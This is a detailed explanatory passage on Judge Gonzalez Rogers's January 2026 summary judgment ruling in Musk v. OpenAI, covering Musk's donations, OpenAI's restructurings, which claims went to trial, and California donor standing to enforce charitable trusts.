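# The January 2026 ruling that sent Musk v. OpenAI to a jury

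## OpenAI, Musk's donations and the dispute between them

In *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in federal court in Oakland, California, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of his co-founders of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. On 15 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide most of the case without a trial, and it went to a jury that spring. On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims on trial.

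Both sides accept most of the facts behind the case. In a footnote to her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers (2026) writes that neither side disputes the existence of the facts in the exhibits, though they may disagree about how to frame them and how much they matter. For instance, both sides agree that OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, but they disagree about whether doing so broke a promise to Musk.

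### The nonprofit and its purposes

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in December 2015. They had spent months discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental work, and concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop it. They agreed that safety should be a "first-class requirement", and that the nonprofit would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk and Altman became co-chairs of the nonprofit.

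OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that created the company under Delaware law, set out these aims in legal terms. OpenAI (2025) quoted it in the motion that led to the January ruling. The company's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". To open source a technology is to publish it so that anyone can use and change it. The words "when applicable" weaken the commitment a good deal, and Gonzalez Rogers left them out when she quoted it. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to commit only to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit, again when applicable.

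The founding papers also ruled out organising OpenAI for the private gain of any person, with no such qualification. Their wording therefore gave Musk a stronger basis for complaining about private gain than about closed technology.

### Musk's gifts

Musk was one of the largest donors from the start. Gonzalez Rogers put his gifts at approximately $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Eight quarterly gifts would total $40 million, so Musk cannot have made one in every quarter of both years. Subtracting the rent leaves a little over $25 million, or about five payments, which fits OpenAI's account that he stopped making them in 2017.

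The court puts Musk's donations to OpenAI at $38 million, as do most reports of the trial. Some accounts give a total of $44 million, a figure already in use when Musk asked for an injunction in late 2024. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) wrongly describes Musk as "investing" the $38 million. These were charitable donations, and he received no shares for them. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, Musk asked Altman to be explicit that Musk had no financial interest in it.

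Musk supplied a little under 30% of the approximately $133.2 million in charitable contributions that OpenAI reported between 2016 and 2020. That total was a small part of the $1 billion that OpenAI said donors had committed when it announced its founding in a blog post. Musk sent his money through charitable intermediaries, which later gave OpenAI one of its main arguments against him.

### The 2017 talks and Musk's departure

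In 2017 the founders grew worried that building AGI would take far more capital than donations could supply, and they considered several ways to restructure. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla", his electric car company, "as its cash cow". Gonzalez Rogers recounted this proposal among the events of 2017, but her summary of OpenAI's argument later in the order dates it to February 2018.

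OpenAI treats the Tesla idea as proof that Musk was content for the organisation to become a business. That reading is possible, but a car company paying a laboratory's bills is not quite the same as a laboratory earning profits for shareholders, and Musk insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". Musk also wanted control, which the other founders would not give him, as John Ruwitch reported in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). After he threatened in September 2017 to stop funding OpenAI, Altman and Brockman told him they wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, but Brockman's private notes from that autumn suggest otherwise.

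Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and agreed to "continue to donate and advise". He kept paying the rent, which came to just under $10 million more, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020. About a quarter of his giving therefore came after he left the board, and some of it came after OpenAI publicly announced a for-profit arm. Musk can point to those payments as a sign that he still believed what Altman and Brockman had told him. But they also make it harder to argue that he found the for-profit arm intolerable when he learned of it.

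### OpenAI LP, the for-profit arm of 2019

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which investors and employees would hold stakes as limited partners and the nonprofit would have control as general partner. OpenAI (2019) said it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission.

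Unlike ordinary shareholders, investors in OpenAI LP agreed to a cap on their returns, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. It also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

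The profit cap might never benefit the nonprofit, which would receive no share of the residual returns until the partnership reached it. A witness testifying for OpenAI put the cap "north of $250 billion". Musk calls it "illusory", which was not an unreasonable description in 2019, when OpenAI LP had around 100 employees and no significant commercial products. The cap looked easier to reach by May 2026, when AP gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, though a valuation is not the same as profit paid out to investors.

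After creating the partnership, OpenAI moved all of the nonprofit's employees into it, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed up to then. This transfer is central to Musk's complaint, because it left the charity supervising a business that held nearly everything the donations had paid for. Part of it was public. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the partnership now employed most of its staff, but it did not mention the intellectual property. Altman had sent Musk drafts of both the terms and the announcement. According to Gonzalez Rogers, though, no evidence suggests that he told Musk about the transfer of assets or the specifics of the cap. (The hundredfold multiple for first-round investors was in the announcement for anyone to read.)

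Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI's for-profit side between 2019 and 2023. During that period, OpenAI Global, LLC replaced OpenAI LP as the entity in which investors held their interests.

### The October 2025 restructuring

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On 29 November 2024 Musk asked the court to block an early version of the restructuring, and the court refused, according to a later OpenAI filing (2026). After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

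OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of others. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

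OpenAI has removed the caps on returns to investors and staff. Under the 2019 arrangement, the nonprofit was paid last but owned everything above the caps. It now owns about a quarter of the company and shares in its value from the first dollar. Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, presented this as a gain in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". His point is fair but incomplete, because OpenAI predicted in 2019 that success would bring in orders of magnitude more than it would owe its investors and staff. If that prediction proves right, the old terms would have given the nonprofit far more than a quarter, and the warrant makes up only some of the difference.

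The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained several commitments about control before agreeing not to object. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. It is harder to judge how independent the Foundation will be in practice, since at the start all its directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

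The January order does not rule on OpenAI's completed restructuring, because OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment eleven days before the restructuring closed and the judge's account of the facts ends in September 2025.

### What each side argues

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing on whether it could go ahead, and filed the federal case in August. He told the jury that the matter was simple and that "it's not OK to steal a charity." He says he donated on two conditions, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would be open source. He alleges that Altman and Brockman reassured him about the first while secretly planning a for-profit company, then moved the staff and technology into that company and treated the nonprofit, in his lawyers' word, as a "shell". His lawyers argued that after a $10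 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI gave up on open source and safety and enriched its investors and insiders. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his own stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk maintains that he did not discover the full extent of the alleged conduct until 2023.

OpenAI argues that nobody promised Musk a permanent nonprofit, that his gifts carried no conditions, and that he brought his claims years too late. Its lawyers say that he supported a for-profit arm himself and turned against OpenAI because he could not control it and because it did well without him. They also say that he has a commercial motive, and in its motion OpenAI described the suit as the work of "a frustrated commercial competitor seeking to slow down a mission-driven market leader". Musk launched a rival for-profit AI company, xAI, in 2023. It is also a plaintiff in the lawsuit, but the January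 ruling does not cover its claims. OpenAI has filed counterclaims against Musk, including one for unfair competition, which the judge deferred to a later phase of the case.

Musk competes with OpenAI, but a business rival can still have a sound claim. None of the claims in the January ruling requires the plaintiff to have good motives, and Gonzalez Rogers decided them without discussing Musk's. The rivalry probably matters more as a reason to doubt his account of when he realised that something was wrong, since he went to court only after he had a competing company to protect.

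### What summary judgment decides

Summary judgment is a ruling that decides a claim without a trial. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the side that asks for it must show "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and that the law entitles it to win. A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and a dispute about it is genuine if the evidence would let a reasonable jury decide it either way. OpenAI and Microsoft each asked for summary judgment. Gonzalez Rogers heard their arguments on 7 January 2026 and ruled eight days later.

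At this stage the judge must view all the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, here Musk, and draw every justified inference in his favour. If an email can fairly be read two ways, she adopts the reading that helps him. She then decides whether a trial is needed, without trying to work out what probably happened.

Musk still needed evidence. He would carry the burden of proof at trial, so the defendants could defeat a claim by pointing out that he had no evidence for a necessary part of it. OpenAI relied on this requirement in its motion, quoting an appeals court's remark that the burden on a party in Musk's position "is not a light one". One of his claims against Microsoft failed for lack of such evidence.

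Musk testified that he attached conditions to his gifts. OpenAI pointed to its tax filings and audited accounts, which reported no donations with restrictions. Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute and left it for the trial. She could decide questions of pure law herself, such as whether a donor has any right to sue over a gift of this kind, because those do not depend on whom a jury believes.

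A plaintiff survives summary judgment if a jury could find for him when every reasonable doubt is resolved in his favor. At trial he loses that advantage and must persuade the jurors that his version is more likely than not. In January Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute about when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the conduct he was complaining of. In May, after hearing three weeks of evidence, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that question unanimously against him, and the judge remarked that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support them.

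## What the judge decided in January 2026 and which claims survived

### The hearing, the trial date and the written order

At the hearing on 7 January, Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the case was going to trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported the same day that she said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company, but made no formal ruling from the bench. "I think there's plenty of evidence," she said, according to Briefly's *Judge sets trial date for Musk vs Altman showdown*. "It's circumstantial, but that's how these things work." Circumstantial evidence supports a fact only by inference, as when a jury infers from an email that its writer meant to mislead someone, even though nobody admitted it.

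She issued her written order on 15 January, and some coverage confused the two events. Daily Journal's *Musk's lawsuit over AI turning for-profit will go to jury, judge says* (2026), published on 12 January, described her as already "rejecting the company's bid for summary judgment". It also called the case a "fraud and RICO lawsuit", although she had dismissed the claims under RICO, the federal racketeering law, five months earlier.

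The written order gives no trial date. Gonzalez Rogers fixed the date in a separate order on 13 January, which set the trial to begin on 27 April, as AFP's *Musk vs OpenAI trial set for April 27* (2026) reported. MLex's *US trial between Musk, OpenAI set to begin April 27 in Oakland* (2026) counted 19 trial dates, running to 22 May. (She also ordered breakfast for the jurors on the first day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), a blog post that misdates the hearing to 8 January.)

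The trial date moved at least twice, so earlier reports of a March trial were correct when they appeared. In April 2025 the judge chose 16 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025). By the January hearing the date was 30 March.

### The result for each claim

The January ruling was on OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions for summary judgment, which Musk needed evidence to defeat. Atkins (2026) describes it correctly in *OpenAI, Microsoft Must Face Musk Fraud Fight In April Trial*, but press accounts often call it a refusal to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), for instance, reported that the judge had rejected requests "to dismiss claims by Musk". A motion to dismiss comes early in a case and tests whether the complaint would amount to a valid claim if everything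 in it were true. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss in 2025.

The ruling covered six counts. Musk had brought one of them, unjust enrichment, against both OpenAI and Microsoft, and the outcome was different for each. The court calls Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI companies the "OpenAI defendants."

| Count | Claim | Defendant | What Musk alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
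| IV | Unjust enrichment | OpenAI defendants | They kept a benefit from his gifts that it would be unfair to keep | To trial |
| VI | Constructive fraud | OpenAI defendants | They misled him in breach of a duty of trust, whether or not they meant to deceive | To trial |
| VII | Fraud | OpenAI defendants | They knowingly gave him false assurances, and he relied on them | To trial |
| XVIII | Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI defendants | They did not use his gifts for the charitable purpose he gave them for | To trial |
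| IV | Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | It kept a benefit at his expense | Ended |
| V | Tortious interference with contract | Microsoft | It induced OpenAI to break a contract with him | Ended |
| XIX | Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft | It knowingly helped OpenAI breach a duty of trust it owed him | To trial |

Breach of contract is not among the surviving claims, though some reports listed it. It is easy to confuse with unjust enrichment, which lawyers also call a "quasi-contract" claim. In such a claim, the court treats the parties as if they had made an agreement, so that one of them has to give back what it should not keep. Musk had also claimed breach of an implied contract, but he dropped that claim three months before the ruling.

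OpenAI won nothing, and Microsoft's wins on two claims did little to weaken Musk's case. According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Musk's side conceded at the hearing that the interference claim could not stand without the contract claim he had abandoned. His side also conceded that the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft relied on the same evidence as the aiding and abetting claim and sought the same relief. Gonzalez Rogers therefore ended it as a separate claim, but Musk could still seek that relief if he proved that Microsoft had aided a breach. *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward*, a short post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, mentions this point, but Bloomberg Law's longer report does not.

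Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman's private notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive, and at this stage she had to adopt the reading that favoured Musk. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff overstated the ruling when he told Bloomberg Law that it confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances" by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and said it looked forward to showing this at trial.

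The order did not settle which OpenAI companies could be held liable on which claims. It grouped 18 of them with Altman and Brockman, whereas Musk's complaint brought the charitable trust claim only against the two men and the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers confirmed the April trial date in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) and gave the parties until 20 March to file an agreement on how a verdict would affect the various companies.

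### How 26 claims became five

Musk dropped his February 2024 state lawsuit that June. He filed the federal suit alone on 5 August and expanded it to 26 claims on 14 November. His company xAI joined as a plaintiff, as did Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who had also worked for Musk. Musk added as defendants Microsoft; Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI; and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had attended OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also named California's attorney general, who had not responded to efforts to bring him in as a plaintiff.

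The plaintiffs then asked the judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the other side until trial. They wanted her to stop agreements that kept investors from funding OpenAI's rivals, overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, and deals between OpenAI and companies in which the defendants had a financial interest. She refused all four requests on 4 March 2025.

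Musk came closest to winning a preliminary injunction with his claim about OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers called his chance of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up". He had no contract or deed of gift, only emails and social media posts. Some of the emails supported him, including reassurances from Altman and Brockman, but OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that the public would suffer serious harm if a charity used tax-subsidised money to become a business. But Musk had to show that he would probably win, and a toss-up was not enough. The same degree of doubt helped him at summary judgment. By then he also had Brockman's private notes, which OpenAI had to hand over during the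 case.

The request about investors was much less successful. xAI relied on three newspaper articles saying that OpenAI had asked its backers not to fund competitors, and admitted that it could not produce a statement from any investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had only warned certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a rival. The judge gave the articles little weight. She also pointed out that xAI had raised over $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, which made it hard to see what irreparable harm it had suffered. The week after the injunction hearing, Musk sent OpenAI's board a $97.375 billion offer for all of OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. The judge observed that this offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

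In the same order, the judge dismissed the claims about overlapping boards and self-dealing, which left 24 claims. Hoffman and Templeton had both left their OpenAI roles before Musk complained about the overlap. The self-dealing claim required current membership in the nonprofit, and neither Musk nor Zilis was still a member.

She thought the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028. In March she offered instead to try the trust claim in the autumn of 2025, perhaps with the related contract claims, if the other claims waited. Both sides agreed that month to a faster trial, according to Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025). On 4 April she set the trial for spring 2026 and split the case into two phases. The parties proposed different lists of claims for phase one, and she adopted OpenAI's, which went well beyond the trust and contract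 claims and included fraud and racketeering.

On 1 May Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, ended five more claims for good:

- **Breach of an express contract.** Everyone agreed that no single document set out a contract, and she did not accept that emails between 2015 and 2019 added up to one.
- **Aiding and abetting fraud.** Musk alleged false promises up to early 2019, but Microsoft did nothing that could have assisted OpenAI's move towards profit until July of that year.
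- **False advertising under California law.** Musk had helped to write the December 2015 statements that he said had misled him.
- **Breach of fiduciary duty to OpenAI, and aiding and abetting that breach.** Musk and Zilis had brought these two claims on OpenAI's behalf, and had no right to do so.

She dismissed three other claims but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. One alleged a breach of the implied covenant of good faith, which is a promise, read into every contract by law, not to deprive the other side of the contract's benefits. The other two alleged racketeering and a conspiracy to commit it. Musk's lawyers tried again in Toberoff and Parkkinen's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 May. It alleged that Altman and Brockman had committed wire fraud by soliciting donations in emails that made false promises, and it listed payments from May 2016 to September 2020 totaling $44,563,500.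 That total matches the $44 million that some accounts give for Musk's donations and is about $6.5 million more than the figure in the January order.

The new complaint has 21 counts, and the January order uses its numbering, so the charitable trust claim, previously Count XX, is now Count XVIII. Two of the 21 counts were already no longer active. The lawyers acknowledged that the judge had dismissed the express contract claim but left it in because other claims relied on its allegations. The claim about overlapping boards also kept a number, Count XV, which explains the gap in the January order's list of remaining claims.

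On 12 August Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the three rewritten claims without another chance to amend, leaving sixteen claims in the case. Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) identifies the dismissed claims as the implied covenant and racketeering claims.

Musk himself dropped the claim for breach of an implied contract, meaning a contract inferred from people's conduct rather than their words. The May order had told him to choose between "a quasi-contract or unjust enrichment claim", a puzzling instruction, since the same order treats those as two names for one claim. After a further order on the subject, he notified the court on 9 October that he would pursue unjust enrichment and drop the implied contract claim. OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment eight days later and wrote that Musk had "jettisoned his lead contract claim entirely".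 Without that claim, the interference claim against Microsoft could not succeed either, because it required a contract for Microsoft to have interfered with.

The judge had dismissed ten claims at the pleading stage, and Musk had abandoned or conceded two. That left 15 when she ruled in January, six in phase one and nine in phase two. She ended one of the phase-one claims and sent the other five to trial. The nine phase-two claims were still pending, so Musk had lost less of his case than the drop to five suggests. In April, Musk withdrew his fraud claims, and Fortune (2026) counted two claims left for the jury trial.

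### The claims left for phase two

Seven of the nine claims in phase two are about competition. Two fall under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which prohibits attempts to monopolise a market and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two more fall under the Clayton Act, which covers exclusive dealing and mergers that may reduce competition. Another two fall under California's antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, and one under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which restricts selling below cost to injure competitors. The last two claims allege unfair competition under California law and false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and advertising.

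These claims matter more to xAI than to Musk personally. When Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction, she ruled that Musk had no standing, or right to sue, over the alleged investor boycott, because any injury was to xAI. His lawyers had told her that they did not regard Musk and xAI as the same.

In a footnote to the May 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the Lanham Act claim only "as to Musk", because he could not show that he had suffered an injury as a consumer of OpenAI's products and he was not himself the company that competed with OpenAI. xAI's claim survived. OpenAI's motion therefore accurately lists the claim among "Musk's claims" that the judge had dismissed, while footnote 5 of the January order accurately includes it among the claims still to come for the "Plaintiffs". OpenAI's list also includes interference with contract and aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty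 to Musk, which the judge had dismissed against OpenAI's companies but not against Microsoft.

The false advertising claim also concerns the safety of OpenAI's products, a subject largely absent from the January ruling. The *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI misled customers about safety, drawing them away from xAI. It says, for example, that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before a Google launch, without completing safety tests.

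Phase two also includes OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. OpenAI (2025) filed them on 9 April 2025, accusing him of "pretending to represent the public" while trying to block a restructuring similar to one he had once recommended. The January order lists two counterclaims, one for unfair competition and one for tortious interference with prospective economic advantage, which means wrongfully disrupting business that OpenAI could expect to win. Both concern the $97.375 billion offer. OpenAI says the offer was a sham and objects that Musk made his letter of intent public, according to *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025).

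Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, and she refused in the same August 2025 order that ended his racketeering claims. California law generally protects what people say as part of a lawsuit, but according to Mealey's, she found that his statements to the media about the bid were too far removed from the lawsuit to be protected.

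## The charitable trust claim: whether a donor can sue and whether the gifts had conditions

Of Musk's claims, the charitable trust claim most closely matches his complaint that OpenAI's leaders stole a charity. Under California law, a charitable trust requires a clear intention to create it by the settlor (the person who creates the trust), property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. Whoever holds the property must use it for that purpose.

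In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to enforce a trust, and that his gifts had never created one because he had not given them for a specific purpose. (The motion did not argue that Musk had brought the trust claim too late, though the claim failed for that reason in May.) Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Musk on standing and found a factual dispute about whether his gifts had a specific purpose. The standing ruling is the bolder of the two, since courts have traditionally not let donors sue to enforce charitable trusts.

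### Why the attorney general usually enforces charitable trusts

A private trust benefits particular people, who can sue if the trustee misuses the money. A charitable trust benefits the public or some large part of it, such as the poor, and usually no member of that group can sue on behalf of the others. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), the California Court of Appeal explained that for this reason the state attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and is generally the proper party to enforce them. The rule also spares charities from defending lawsuits by every dissatisfied donor.

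The leading case on exceptions is the Supreme Court of California's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). The college, a charity, had trained osteopaths since 1914 and raised money to do so. In 1961 most of its trustees began turning it into an ordinary medical school, and three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general had reviewed the plan, concluded that it would not harm the public interest, and refused to let the three sue in the state's name.

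Justice Traynor, writing for the majority, let the trustees sue in their own right. He reasoned that the attorney general may not hear about wrongdoing inside a charity, or may be too busy to act on it. Trustees are few and know the charity well, so their lawsuits are unlikely to be harassment. Traynor also held that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. That principle helps Musk because it means OpenAI cannot defend itself simply by showing that a richer company does more good.

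But the three osteopaths in *Holt* were trustees. Musk would have been in much the same position if he had sued while he was still on OpenAI's board. As a former director, he had to rely on Traynor's statement that a person with "a sufficient special interest" may sue, and on a passing reference to the interest of donors who direct how a charity should use their gifts. Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that the reference to donors was dicta, meaning it was not needed for the decision and does not bind later courts.

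OpenAI relied on a different sentence, which Traynor had quoted from a 1931 case. Under that rule, only someone with "some definite interest in the property" can object to what happens to it: a trustee, a beneficiary, or a person with a reversionary interest, which is a right to get the property back. Musk had no right to get his money back and had told the court so.

### The donor in L.B. Research

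Musk's best California case is the Court of Appeal's *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). In July 2000, L.B. Research gave $1 million to endow a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA's medical school. The signed agreement listed the professor's required qualifications and obliged UCLA to send the donor annual accounts. In 2003 the donor sued, alleging that UCLA had chosen somebody unqualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could enforce the gift, and it won in the trial court but lost on appeal.

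OpenAI told Gonzalez Rogers that the donor in that case could sue because it had kept a reversionary interest. She corrected this in a footnote, and the agreement supports her. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the medical school at UC San Francisco, or to another University of California campus if the programme there closed, and none of it would return to the donor. The appeal court therefore let a donor sue who had no right to get the gift back, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that California always requires such a right.

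Even so, the case supports Musk less than the judge suggested. The appeal court decided that the gift was a conditional contract, not a charitable trust. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation* summarises the decision the same way. The court then said it would have let the donor sue even if the gift had been a trust, because the attorney general's power does not shut the donor out "in this type of case". Gonzalez Rogers quoted this passage as the court's reason for rejecting UCLA's argument, but left out its opening words, "Had we concluded otherwise".

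The passage is more than an aside, since the court said at the start of its opinion that the donor had standing "in either event". But the court used "this type of case" to mean one in which the donor had a signed agreement, a list of conditions and a right to annual accounts. Musk had no such document, and by January he no longer had a contract claim either.

The law-journal article *A Charitable Catch-22* says *L.B. Research* appears to be "the beginning of a change in California law" towards donor standing. It attributes the pressure for change to an attorney general's office with too many duties and too little money to make enforcing gifts a priority, but says that letting every minor donor sue would burden charities.

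OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing. It cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appeal decision, for the rule that a settlor without a reversionary interest "lacks standing to bring an action to enforce the trust". It also cited two federal trial court decisions, from 2016 and April 2025, that read *L.B. Research* narrowly. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that OpenAI had cited no new case law to suggest that her earlier ruling on standing was wrong, but she discussed none of the three decisions. She should at least have addressed *Patton*, because it is more recent than *L.B. Research* and comes from the same level of court.

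### From the Second Restatement to the Third

Her main support was the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts choose whether to follow a Restatement. *Holt* relied on the Second Restatement, published in 1959. Section 391 allowed people with a special interest to enforce a charitable trust but excluded the settlor and the settlor's heirs. Section 94 of the Third Restatement, published in 2012, lists the settlor among those who may sue. The reason given in a comment is society's interest in "honoring reasonable expectations of settlors and the donor public".

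The text that *Holt* relied on would therefore have denied Musk standing, while its replacement would give it to him. OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the new rule, which the Third Restatement's own commentary calls "a departure" from traditional doctrine. It also argued that a federal court applying state law must take that law as it stands and not predict how it might change. OpenAI quoted the legal scholar Iris Goodwin, who wrote in 2005 that nearly all modern American authorities deny donors standing to enforce restricted gifts to public charities unless the gift document expressly reserves a reversion. Goodwin's survey is good evidence of the traditional rule, but it is seven years older than section 94.

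Gonzalez Rogers replied in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that California's trust law changes with the common law, which the state's Probate Code adopts. California courts had turned to the Third Restatement in several cases. The most relevant was a 2022 dispute within Narcotics Anonymous, in which the Court of Appeal observed that the Third Restatement had "updated the relevant provision" on who may enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI, she wrote, had cited no case requiring California to adopt the new Restatement "phrase-by-phrase".

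The Narcotics Anonymous case is useful to Musk because it deals with the same rule. But as OpenAI pointed out, the people who wanted to sue there were potential beneficiaries, so the court had no reason to decide anything about settlors. In another case the judge cited, the court said only that it "may look to" the Third Restatement "for guidance". Taking guidance from a text does not mean adopting every change in it, especially one that reverses an express exclusion. The judge may well have correctly predicted what the California Supreme Court would decide, but OpenAI objected to her making such a prediction at all.

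The judge added that Musk would have standing through a special interest in any case. This alternative ground still depends partly on his being a settlor, because it rests partly on a comment to the Third Restatement under which every settlor has a special interest. She also relied on the conditions Musk placed on his gifts, for which she found "some factual support", and on his continuing right to give advice. But he could enforce that right only against the funds that passed on his money, not against OpenAI.

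### How Musk's money reached OpenAI

Most of the money came through donor-advised funds or a fiscal sponsor, and OpenAI argued that this alone defeated the claim. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how donor-advised funds work in *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a decision both sides argued over. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, often affiliated with an investment company, and deducts the gift from that year's taxable income. The sponsor holds the money in a separate account while the donor recommends, perhaps over many years, which charities should get it. The sponsor owns the money and may refuse a recommendation.

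A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that does not yet have its own tax exemption, then passes the money on to the project. Tax rules require the sponsor, not the donor, to control how the project uses the money.

Musk used both arrangements. He first gave to YC.org, a charity connected with the start-up investor Y Combinator, because OpenAI told him to. YC.org had assured him that it could grant the money to OpenAI. Once OpenAI had its own tax exemption, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. His agreements with all three organizations stated that he would no longer control the money and that his gifts were "unconditional and irrevocable". Neither side identified a time when any of the three failed to pass the money to OpenAI as he wished.

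On paper, Musk gave OpenAI no cash. He also claimed to have contributed his time, expertise and reputation, but OpenAI replied that a trust must hold property and that these are not property. He also gave some Tesla cars and named the four employees who should have them. They received the cars, so he had no grounds to complain about that gift.

OpenAI argued that Musk had given up his legal interest in the money before it reached OpenAI, so he could not sue over what happened to it afterwards. It also argued that if there was a trust, the settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, because they owned the money when they granted it. Gonzalez Rogers discussed Musk's loss of legal interest at length. She then quoted the Restatement's definition of a settlor as the person who creates a trust, and said that person was Musk, but she did not explain how he could create a trust with money that by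 then belonged to somebody else.

OpenAI's position is still somewhat unattractive. It knew the money was Musk's, made him its co-chair, and itself chose to have the money sent through YC.org. If OpenAI's argument is right, a charity could tell a donor to give through a sponsor and later rely on the sponsor's involvement to escape its promises to the donor.

### Whether Pinkert bars the claim

To sue in federal court, Musk needed standing under Article III of the US Constitution as well as a right to sue under California law. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and a court can probably remedy. OpenAI relied mainly on *Pinkert* to argue that Musk had no such injury.

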